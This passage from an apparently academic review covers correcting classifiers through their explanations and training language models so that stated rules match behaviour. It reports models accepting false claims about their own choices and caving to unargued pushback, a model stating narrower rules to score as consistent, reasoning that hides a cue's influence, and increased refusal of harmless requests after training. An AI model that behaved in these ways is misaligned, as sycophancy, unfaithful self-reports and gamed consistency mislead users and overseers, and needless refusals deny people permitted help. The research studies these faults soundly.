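The first term penalizes wrong answers. Here $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to answer $k$ for picture $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The second term penalizes wrong reasons. A reviewer sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if pixel $d$ should not matter in picture $n$. The derivative, or gradient, measures how sensitive the model is to that pixel, $x_{nd}$. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters $\theta_i$.

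For the horse classifier, $A$ would be 1 on the pixels of the tag. Halving the model's sensitivity to those pixels would cut the penalty on them to a quarter. The model could still use the tag if doing so improved its answers enough to outweigh the penalty, which is useful when reviewers may have marked something by mistake.

Engineers normally choose a setting like the penalty's strength, $\lambda_1$, by checking accuracy on data held back from training. But here the held-back pictures would have tags too, so models that use the tags would score better. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size.

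On handwritten digits with a misleading grey patch, the network's accuracy was 55% without the penalty and about 96% with it, as good as a network trained on ordinary digits. On a toy problem that two different rules could solve, marking 50 examples (0.2% of the data) was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, as long as every batch of training data included marked examples.

They also propose a procedure for when nobody knows which reason is wrong. Engineers train a model, then train another that is penalized for relying on whatever the first relied on most, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the resulting models. On the digits, a single repetition was enough to overcome the patch.

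### Switching off parts of a model

Correcting one prediction at a time can miss faults that none of the reviewed cases reveal. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, had people review the internal features of text classifiers instead. Each of their networks condensed a text into 30 numbers, called features, and based its answer on them. For each feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most strongly. Ten crowd workers said which answer, if any, the phrases supported. If the majority disagreed with how the network used the feature, the researchers disabled it:

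$$p = \text{softmax}\bigl((W \odot Q)f + b\bigr)$$

The vector $f$ holds the features, $W$ holds their weights, and $b$ holds a constant for each answer. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. $Q$ is a table, initially all ones, that multiplies $W$ entry by entry. Setting a feature's column in $Q$ to zero removes that feature's influence. The researchers then retrained only the final step.

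One network, trained to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies, had learned to use gender. Workers disabled about 11 of its 30 features on average. This reduced two measures of the gender gap in error rates, one from 0.250 to 0.163 and the other from 0.338 to 0.149. Workers left some biased features on because their phrases mixed gender with occupation, such as "she supervises nursing students". When one annotator disabled every feature with prominent gendered phrases, the bias fell further, and the overall score (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) dropped only from 0.950 to 0.933.

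With the same procedure, the crowd's choices increased gender bias in a classifier for abusive language. A single annotator with a stricter rule removed most of the bias but also made the classifier somewhat less accurate. The workers had instructions not to treat gendered words as evidence, so careful instructions and a majority vote don't guarantee a good correction.

Having ten workers review each of 30 features takes 300 judgments. BERT-base, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, has 768 features at the corresponding point, so the same review would take 7,680 judgments. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest reviewing larger components in such models.

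### Replacing the reviewer

Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, replace the human reviewer with a second model, called an internal critic. They took the idea from psychological research showing that people learn better when they explain material to themselves. In one version, a network learns to classify pictures and produces a heat map for each. The critic has to name the class from the heat map alone, and its errors become part of the first network's training signal. The first network therefore learns both to classify pictures correctly and to produce heat maps that help the critic identify the class.

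On digits with a misleading patch, this raised accuracy from 63.5% to 79.0%, although both networks had been trained only on pictures with the patch. One likely reason is that the patch appeared in a random corner, so a map of its position gave the critic little information about the digit. A watermark that always appeared in the same corner would be an excellent clue for the critic, and training might then make the model rely on it more. The critic tests whether an explanation is useful for the task, not whether a person would accept the reason.

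The method failed when colour was the misleading clue. If every nine in the training data is purple, a heat map covers the nine whether the network used its colour or its shape. When some pictures with varied colours were available, an ordinary network reached 87.2% and the self-explaining one 46.0%. Part of that gap may be because the ordinary network trained on the varied pictures directly, while in the self-explaining setup only the critic received them.

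Edited pictures can show whether a model's answer depends on a feature's colour or size, as well as its position. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that edits a picture until the model changes its answer. For example, a smile detector might change its answer when only a copyright tag fades. A teacher sees that the person is still smiling and labels the edited picture "smiling", and the picture is added to the training data. The teacher doesn't need to know about the tag beforehand.

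This method raised accuracy from 51.3% to 79.6% with 1,000 pictures in which the tag was strongly correlated with smiling, compared with 68.7% for the best rival. Another test used a confound from a real laboratory task, identifying follicle types in microscope images of rat ovaries. The model had relied on the follicle's size instead of the surrounding cell layers, and the method raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 83.9%.

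The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after correction, except for FIND, where the figures are macro F1 scores. The tests differ too much to rank the methods. In the FIND test, the network sorted web pages by religion, and workers corrected it by disabling features it had learned from online posts, such as people's names.

| Method | Misleading clue | Before | After | Source of the corrections |
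|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on gradients (Ross and colleagues) | Grey patch | 55 | about 96 | Exact marks on every patch |
| Altered copies (Teso and Kersting) | Shaded patch | 48 | 82 | Simulated reviewer |
| Disabled features (FIND) | Names and other artefacts | 73 | 80 | Crowd workers |
| Internal critic (Stammer and colleagues) | Grey patch | 64 | 79 | A second network |
| Edited pictures (Bender and colleagues) | Copyright tag | 51 | 80 | Mostly a model trained on clean data |

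Most of the large gains came from reviewers who had information that a company with biased records would lack. But Bender and colleagues found that a human teacher helped on a simple task with squares. A teacher who accepted or rejected edits at random reduced the model's performance to chance.

### When only the explanation improves

All these methods need an explanation that exposes the fault. If a heat map had wrongly highlighted the horse and its rider, a reviewer would have approved it and the model would have kept using the tag. Ross and colleagues produced a case like this by combining measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours. Their network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% without the flower measurements, so it relied on them, but LIME identified only one important feature, from the tumour data. A reviewer trying to stop the network from using the flower measurements would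 have found none in the explanation to mark. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) reports a similar warning from Teso that explanatory interactive learning depends on an explainer that can be fragile and unfaithful.

The editing program matters in the same way. When Bender and colleagues replaced theirs with ACE, an older one, the model improved as much on smiles but not at all on squares or tissue slides.

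Even a penalty on the right pixels can miss its target, because a gradient measures only the effect of a small change. Suppose a unit inside the horse classifier responds to the tag's strength $t$, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), according to

$$g(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(t-0.5)}}$$

The unit is almost fully off without the tag and almost fully on with it, but its slope is about 0.0009 at both ends, compared with 5 in the middle. If every training picture has either the full tag or none of it, the penalty is close to zero even though the tag still decides the answer. *Right for Better Reasons*, a follow-up to Ross and colleagues' work, also objects that gradients only approximate a model's decision boundary. Instead, it constrains influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a prediction.

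In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) provide the best evidence on how often this matters. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a misleading clue: a coloured square, a matching background or a tint over the whole image. They then compared methods that penalize a model when its explanations point away from the clothing with methods that change the training pictures.

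The penalties made the explanations look much better, raising the share of the heat map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the misleading clue no longer matched the answer, average accuracy was at most 1.6 points higher than without the penalties. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These averages include weak clues that left little to correct, but the researchers had also chosen the penalty strengths that gave the best accuracy on this same test. Dembinsky and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it directly.

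Improving a model's behaviour can also make explanations of it less faithful. When the background was strongly misleading, training the network on the clothing alone made it more accurate and less dependent on the background, but all six explanation methods tested became less faithful to the network. A company that corrects a model therefore can't assume that the same explanation method will still work.

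Removing the background worked less well against the tint, which also covered the clothing. The same problem arises outside the laboratory, because marking one factor as forbidden does not remove proxies that carry the same information. Pictures from one source may share a colour tone as well as a tag, and a recruitment model that can no longer use age may use the year of graduation instead.

Newer methods try to change the model's behavior as well as its explanations. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses explanations to guide direct edits to a network and needs only a small set of cleaned examples. The edited models were about as accurate on pictures with a misleading pattern as on clean ones, while ordinary retraining helped only slightly. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports better results than gradient penalties on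 three data sets with misleading features.

### Corrections in ordinary language

People usually correct each other in sentences. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) proposes correcting language models the same way, by asking users why they prefer one answer to another. A teacher might say that one explanation's vocabulary suits a particular class better, which is more informative than a vote for that explanation. The paper has no experiments, and it presents the main challenge as turning such comments into lasting changes.

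Comments can improve a single piece of work. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted flaws in texts and had a language model revise the texts with or without a user's comment. The model fixed the flaws more often with the comment, but a judge often preferred the revision made without it. A developer who used such a judge to select revisions for further training could filter out the corrections that users had asked for.

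A correction lasts longer if it changes something the system will use again. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system a joint activity, such as a sports drill, by acting it out and describing it. The system used the same method to explain what it had learned, and they corrected it, usually in a single round. Its programs were then about 17% more complete and about 7% more correct, though the gain in correctness could have been due to chance. A different approach trains language models to match their own explanations without a person's comments.

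### Whether people can tell that a correction worked

Explanations can help people see whether a model has learned the right rule. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three versions of the same series of predictions by an imaginary learner. Without explanations, 35% believed that it had learned the correct rule, compared with 65% when the explanations eventually matched the rule and 12% when they never did. The students were right to rely on the explanations only because the researchers had written them to be informative.

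People who give a system feedback seem to be poor judges of whether it has improved. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) ran three experiments in which the system never changed, although they told many participants that it was learning from their feedback. In the first, 107 people checked whether the system had found the faces in photographs. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around faces. The system was right 80% of the time throughout, but participants thought it was less accurate in the third round than in the first.

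According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy. The first experiment supports this only weakly, since trust did not differ significantly between the groups and the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline ($p = 0.050$). But people who redrew boxes judged that the system had changed more for the worse.

The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants could replace the five words shown as reasons for its choice. Doing so had no detectable effect on their trust or on how accurate they thought the program was, and participants in general wrongly thought it was improving. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing the most relevant words feels like sharing an opinion, while redrawing a box feels like fixing a mistake. The tasks differed in other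 ways too, so this explanation remains untested. A company should test a correction on new cases instead of asking the people who made it whether it worked.

### The corrected model and the self-correcting manager

The manager who rejected an applicant out of dislike gave a respectable but false reason, and could later make it truer by acting on it. People who correct a model through its explanations usually start with a true explanation and change the model so that it no longer applies. The heat map correctly showed that the horse classifier used the tag, and the aim was to make the classifier stop using it. A respectable but false explanation might improve the manager's later conduct, but it would not change the classifier.

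Managers sometimes catch their own inconsistencies, whereas an image classifier usually needs someone else to find the fault. Outsiders can search a model's decisions far more thoroughly than a manager's, though. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that grouped heat maps from the whole collection. They found that another network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding around the pictures, which people inspecting the maps had missed.

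People also help decide what counts as a good reason. A manager told to ignore experience can object that it matters because new staff work alone at night. The models in these studies could not object to bad corrections, so the abusive-language classifier became more biased when the crowd made them. Managers can absorb their colleagues' prejudices too, but they can ask for a justification first.

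A manager can start applying a reason to the next applicant, though habit or weakness of will may prevent this. A model stays the same until engineers retrain or edit it, and the change then applies wherever the company uses the new version. The company can also run every old application through the corrected model, which could help the applicant whose complaint exposed the fault. That applicant would gain nothing if the manager only treated later applicants better.

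## Language models whose explanations and behaviour affect each other

Peters's premise that an explanation system has no influence on the model it explains holds for a heat map of an image classifier, but not for a language model that ranks job applicants and explains its rankings. The same network produces the rankings and the explanations, and each piece of text it writes depends on everything already in the conversation. If the model writes that it rejected the first CV for lack of experience, that sentence becomes part of the input when it assesses the second.

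The sentence normally loses this influence when the conversation ends, but training can create a more lasting link between explanations and decisions. The model uses the same learned weights to decide and to explain, so developers can adjust those weights until its explanations and decisions agree.

### Telling a model that it chose something else

Developers train language models partly on judgments about which of two answers is better. People make many of these judgments, but other language models can make them too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people and models notice when someone switches their choice to the other answer.

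Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of the choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, with the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and a request to justify the choice. People detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), about the same low rate as in the experiments with faces. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its accuracy.

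Participants who missed a swap didn't always adopt the new choice. Only 42 of the 200 justifications clearly drew on the substituted answer, while 69 fitted the answer the participant had chosen. Another 71 were too vague to match either. Some people may have written from memory without reading the page closely.

Wu then gave similar pairs to 15 language models from eight companies. Each model chose an answer and explained why. The next message said matter-of-factly that the model had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1 to 33.0%. The models could find the mistake by checking the conversation, which still contained everything they had read and written, whereas the people's page no longer showed both answers.

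In another version, the model's first reply contained only the letter of its choice. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often, while six detected nearly every false account whether or not their first reply gave reasons. Wu concludes that some models had been matching the user's message against their own earlier text, a shallower ability than monitoring their own preferences.

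But a single letter is also text, and it was enough to expose the false account. For those four models, the written reasons seem to have protected the choice in a way the letter alone did not. Peters would expect roughly this from a reason that binds whoever gave it, but it would also happen if a longer passage simply has more influence on what the model writes next. Replacing the reasons with an equally long passage about something else would help separate these explanations.

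Any protection the reasons gave was weak. In a third version, the user correctly named the model's choice but, without offering an argument, said that the other answer was much better and urged the model to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across the 13 models for which Wu had usable results. A manager who dropped a stated reason whenever a colleague disagreed would hardly be bound by it. Most of these models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or are now old, so current ones may resist better.

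### Sticking to a visible answer

A model can also treat its own words differently from someone else's. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then asked for a final answer, often adding advice attributed to a second language model that did not exist. They left Gemma's first answer visible in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others.

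Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer.

To check whether Gemma was merely copying, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it could always get right, and presented the wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer, so it was still using the question. In another experiment, they told Gemma that the visible answer about a city came from a different language model of similar size. The effect of seeing the answer disappeared, with Gemma changing its answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

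That last result is hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence. Gemma's own first answer gave it no new information, whereas another model's answer might have. Yet only the answer labelled as its own made Gemma less likely to change its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, were also more likely to keep an answer when it was shown to them.

Gemma was too easily swayed by contrary advice as well. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer and a model that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes's theorem, its confidence should fall to

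$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

and it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as the theorem prescribes. In this example, a fall of that size would leave it about 37% sure, so it would switch.

Text matching alone can't explain why the label on an answer mattered. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency, and compare it to people's tendency to favour what they have already chosen. Still, this falls short of the commitment Peters describes. A manager's stated reason is supposed to affect what happens to the next applicant, but Gemma had given only a letter, with no reason that could apply to another case, and the researchers asked it the same question again.

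Researchers could test this directly by having a model explain one applicant's rejection and then assess a second applicant. During the second assessment, the model could see the explanation presented as its own, see it attributed to another model, or not see it at all. If the second decision fitted the stated reason more closely only when the explanation was presented as the model's own, that would be good evidence of a regulative effect within the conversation. Neither Wu nor Kumaran and colleagues ran such a test.

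### Rewarding agreement between rules and responses

Ordinary training does little to connect a model's explanations with its behaviour, because it scores each response separately. A model can learn to give a reassuring answer about its principles in one conversation and respond in ways that contradict them in the next. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should also score how well responses to related questions fit together. They distinguish changing a model's descriptions to match its behaviour from changing its behaviour to match its descriptions, much as de Bruin and Strijbos distinguish downward from upward self-regulation in people.

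Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, developed a training method that can work in either direction, and tested it mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The method pairs a question about the model's policy, $q$, with a concrete request, $x$. For example, $q$ might ask how the model handles requests that involve discrimination, and $x$ might ask for an argument that people should ignore non-western thinkers. The model gives its explanation, $e$, and its response, $y$, separately, so it can't adapt one to the other. A scoring function, $\phi(e,y)$, then measures how well they agree. The two directions of training have the losses

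$$L_{\text{explanation}} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(e,y)\,\log p(e \mid q)\bigr], \qquad L_{\text{behaviour}} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(e,y)\,\log p(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sampled pairs. Developers combine them as

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{explanation}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the program changes only the explanations. It samples several, scores each against the same response and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. With $\lambda = 1$, it does the same with responses, scoring each against the same explanation. Intermediate values change both.

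The researchers first tried this on a task with a known answer. They trained Llama to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own bias, by writing sequences of heads and tails. For half of the coins, the training also included the bias. For 40 of the others, the consistency training rewarded Llama for stating a bias that fitted its own sequences. If a sequence has $h$ heads and $t$ tails, a stated probability of heads $r$ earns

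$$\phi = \frac{h\log r + t\log(1-r)}{h+t}$$

For 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated bias of 0.7 receives a reward of −0.61, compared with −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.76 for 0.9. The reward is therefore highest when the stated bias matches the behaviour.

$R^2$ measures the match over many coins. It is 1 if every report is right and 0 if the reports do no better than giving the average bias for every coin. On the 40 coins, it rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On ten coins left out of the consistency training, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as high as for a model that had learned the true biases of the 40 coins directly. Llama had apparently learned something general about reporting its own tendencies.

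### Changing the rule or changing the response

Most explanations can't be scored with a formula, so for safety rules, Pres and colleagues used eight copies of the original Llama as a jury. Each was told to favour or reject a particular moral outlook, such as concern for overall welfare, and judged whether a response followed the stated rule. A model could earn a perfect score by saying it would refuse every request and then refusing them all. To prevent this when updating behaviour, the researchers also rewarded Llama for engaging with requests that the rule didn't exclude.

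The two directions of training gave very different results on one test request. A user asked for help with applicants' CVs and personal statements, including flagging candidates from minority backgrounds who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". Llama originally offered to do the analysis, although its stated rule excluded content that promoted discrimination. It refused after behaviour training, but after explanation training it still offered to help, and its rule now excluded things like recipes for explosives. The jury gave both results full marks for consistency.

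The table shows the main results. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests. For the third row, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as an auditor, read each stated rule and wrote requests that Llama would refuse if it followed the rule. For the last row, Gemini predicted Llama's responses to 400 borderline requests with and without the rule. A negative figure means the rule caused more errors than it removed.

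| Measure | Before training | Explanations updated | Both updated | Behaviour updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench failures | 15% | Below 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 99% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| Refusals where the rule promised one | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Prediction errors removed by the rule | −9% | 81% | 66% | −29% |

Behaviour training nearly eliminated the HarmBench failures, but the model then refused one in ten harmless requests, up from one in a hundred. Its scores on a general knowledge test stayed within about two percentage points of the original, whether the researchers updated its behaviour or its explanations.

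Much of the rise from 36% to 92% may have come from Llama stating narrower rules rather than following its rules more closely. Gemini wrote new requests for each rule, so a rule that excluded only extreme material led to requests that Llama would probably have refused anyway. The 400 borderline requests are a better test because they stayed the same throughout. Gemini predicted about 73% of the responses correctly without the rule, and the reported gain implies about 95% with it. But on this test too, the narrower rules may have helped Gemini mainly by showing how little Llama refuses.

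Behaviour training is the closest parallel to a manager living up to a stated reason, yet the stated rules were poor guides to the resulting behaviour. Llama became more predictable, but mostly to someone who hadn't read the rule. Gemini's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour without the rule rose to 78.5%, and the figures imply that reading the rule lowered it to about 72%. Pres and colleagues explain that Llama's original rules were vague, so following them made it generally more cautious, which an outsider would expect anyway.

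They also trained a version whose judge saw only the response, with no stated rule, and assessed whether it fitted Llama's values. That version did slightly better on the auditor's test than behaviour training, so it's unclear how much the stated rule contributed, as opposed to the judge's general standard for a good response.

Very vague rules are the easiest to follow consistently. In early attempts, the model often ended up giving "be safe" as its principle in every situation. Almost any response can be interpreted as safe, so this principle doesn't help users predict what the model will do. To get more specific rules, the researchers asked for concrete, testable criteria, and they hoped that jurors with different outlooks would disagree about vague ones.

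The problem occurred again with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, which complied with most requests in the training data. A vague rule and a precise one scored equally well because few cases showed when the model would refuse. Explanation training produced only limited gains. For the same reason, a recruitment model would need training cases on both sides of its stated criteria, including well-qualified applicants it rejected.

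### Explanations that keep up with the model

Training a model to explain itself may change how it behaves, so an accurate explanation can go out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that explanations sometimes change to match the new behaviour without new training examples.

In their main experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". They recorded its answers with and without the hint, then trained it to say how its answer would change if someone removed the hint. The loss was

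$$L = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(e_0 \mid q)\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The first term trains the model to give explanation $e_0$, which describes the original model's behaviour. The second penalizes the new model, $p$, for answering differently from the original, $p_0$. KL divergence measures the difference between their probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

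The penalty reduced the change in behaviour but didn't prevent it. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B either way. The correct explanation for the original model is that removing the hint changes the answer to B, and for the trained model it is that nothing changes. On new questions where the correct explanations for the two models differed, the trained model's explanation fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time.

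Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with moral judgments of Reddit posts, asking whether the verdict would change if the system prompt presented the story differently. They also tested refusals, asking whether Qwen would still refuse if a prompt about the user's role were removed. The explanations followed current behaviour in 82% of the disagreements over moral judgments and 63% of those over refusals. Models of up to 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the questions with hints.

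The researchers looked for a connection inside the network by copying internal activations from one question into another and measuring how far this shifted the answer and the explanation. Across different places in the network, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 in a model trained without it, and about 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty partly used the same internal information to answer and to explain. The evidence is more mixed for answers given without the hint, where the shifts correlated only when the researchers copied in one direction.

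The effect depended on how the researchers trained the model. Without the penalty, behaviour changed much more and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one, although even a small penalty reversed this. In another experiment, they kept replacing the training explanations so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70% matched, but at 60% or less the explanations became inaccurate about both versions of the model.

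That threshold isn't universal. The researchers had raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, because wrong explanations did little damage at the usual rate. At that usual rate, explanations of a Llama model's behaviour still produced the effect in Qwen, even though they agreed with Qwen's own in only 53% of cases. The effect was absent when the researchers used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added parameters, and made that set too small. The effect grew at high learning rates, where the model's behaviour had changed the most. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their main hypothesis that the training explanations must stay close to the model's current behaviour.

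Explanations can also follow changes from other training, which is the most useful result for a company that regularly retrains its model. The researchers taught Qwen to answer science questions full of made-up words, without giving it any explanations for those questions. Qwen then described, with 90.5% accuracy, how a hint affected its answers. Its explanations also kept up when training on warm, empathetic replies shifted its behaviour. However, the format was narrow, because the model only had to say whether its answer would change and to what.

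This method changes the explanation to match the behaviour, and the penalty is meant to keep the behaviour from changing. It is closer to a person admitting their real reasons than to a person changing their conduct to match the reasons they gave. A rejected applicant could get a more accurate explanation, but the model would be no less likely to reject the next person for the same bad reason.

### Other methods and larger models

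Hase and Potts (2026) used the largest models of these training studies, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, they trained both to write reasoning that would let another model predict their answers to related questions. In one version, a question included a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The predicting model read the reasoning and predicted what the answer would be without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the trained model rewrote its reasoning to be more open about the cue's influence and learned from the corrected version.

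They scored the predictions by

$$\sqrt{\text{share of real influences detected} \times \text{share of uninfluenced answers recognised}}$$

A reader who always assumed the cue had influenced the answer would detect every real influence but score zero, because they would never recognise an uninfluenced answer. Training raised this score by about 35 percentage points. Prediction accuracy rose by only about two points for more general variations on a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer.

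Hase and Potts point out that a trained model may keep relying on the cue. A recruitment model trained this way might disclose that an applicant's age lowered the score and then mark down the next older applicant too. The disclosure would still give someone grounds to complain.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used a simpler method in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They hid each word of a text in turn, recorded how far the model's confidence in its answer fell, and then trained the model to name the word with the largest effect. When a 13-billion-parameter model judged whether short messages were positive or negative, hiding the word it named changed its answer 14% of the time before training and 25.5% afterwards. Training with one style of explanation often improved other styles too, but most scores stayed below 50%. As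 in other deletion tests, a low score doesn't prove that the named words had no influence.

Guo and colleagues also cite OpenAI's work on training language models to make honest "confessions". The open models that Hase and Potts trained are much less capable than the best current models, but the larger models in their study gained more from the training than the smaller ones. This is a reason to expect similar methods to work on frontier models, though it doesn't show that those models' behaviour would follow their explanations.

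### What critics of Peters gain from these results

Peters's argument still applies to LIME and to any other separate program that explains a finished model. But the general premise that explanations don't influence a machine's behaviour now needs an exception. During behaviour training, a rule that Llama has stated determines which responses are rewarded, and this changes how Llama responds later. The stated reason therefore influences Llama's later behaviour even if it didn't describe its earlier behaviour, as Peters argues happens in people.

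Peters expected designers to avoid such feedback because restricting a model to a short list of reasons would make it less accurate. Llama's general knowledge scores changed little, which is some evidence against this, but the training concerned refusals, and a short rule can often determine when to refuse. Predicting which employees will stay, by contrast, may depend on combinations of factors that nobody can put into a sentence. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discourage effective strategies that are hard to describe.

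Llama's weights also stay fixed once training ends, so a rule it generates in a conversation affects its later responses only within that conversation. The training did make its rules and responses agree better on types of request that the training had not covered, which may reduce the need for correction.

Managers also learn their standards of consistency from parents, teachers and colleagues, which weakens the complaint that a model's consistency comes from outside. But developers choose whether a model's explanation or its behaviour has to change. A company that wants an easy way to look consistent can keep its model's decisions the same and train the model to state weaker principles. A manager can do the same by professing lower standards, but colleagues who remember the old ones may object. The jury in Self-CTRL, by contrast, had no record of Llama's earlier rule.

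A stated reason can match a model's behaviour and still be a bad reason. The jurors had to decide whether a response followed the stated rule, not whether the rule was fair. A model that said it preferred applicants under 30 and then selected them would deserve a high score for consistency, though a rejected applicant of 50 would at least know what to challenge.
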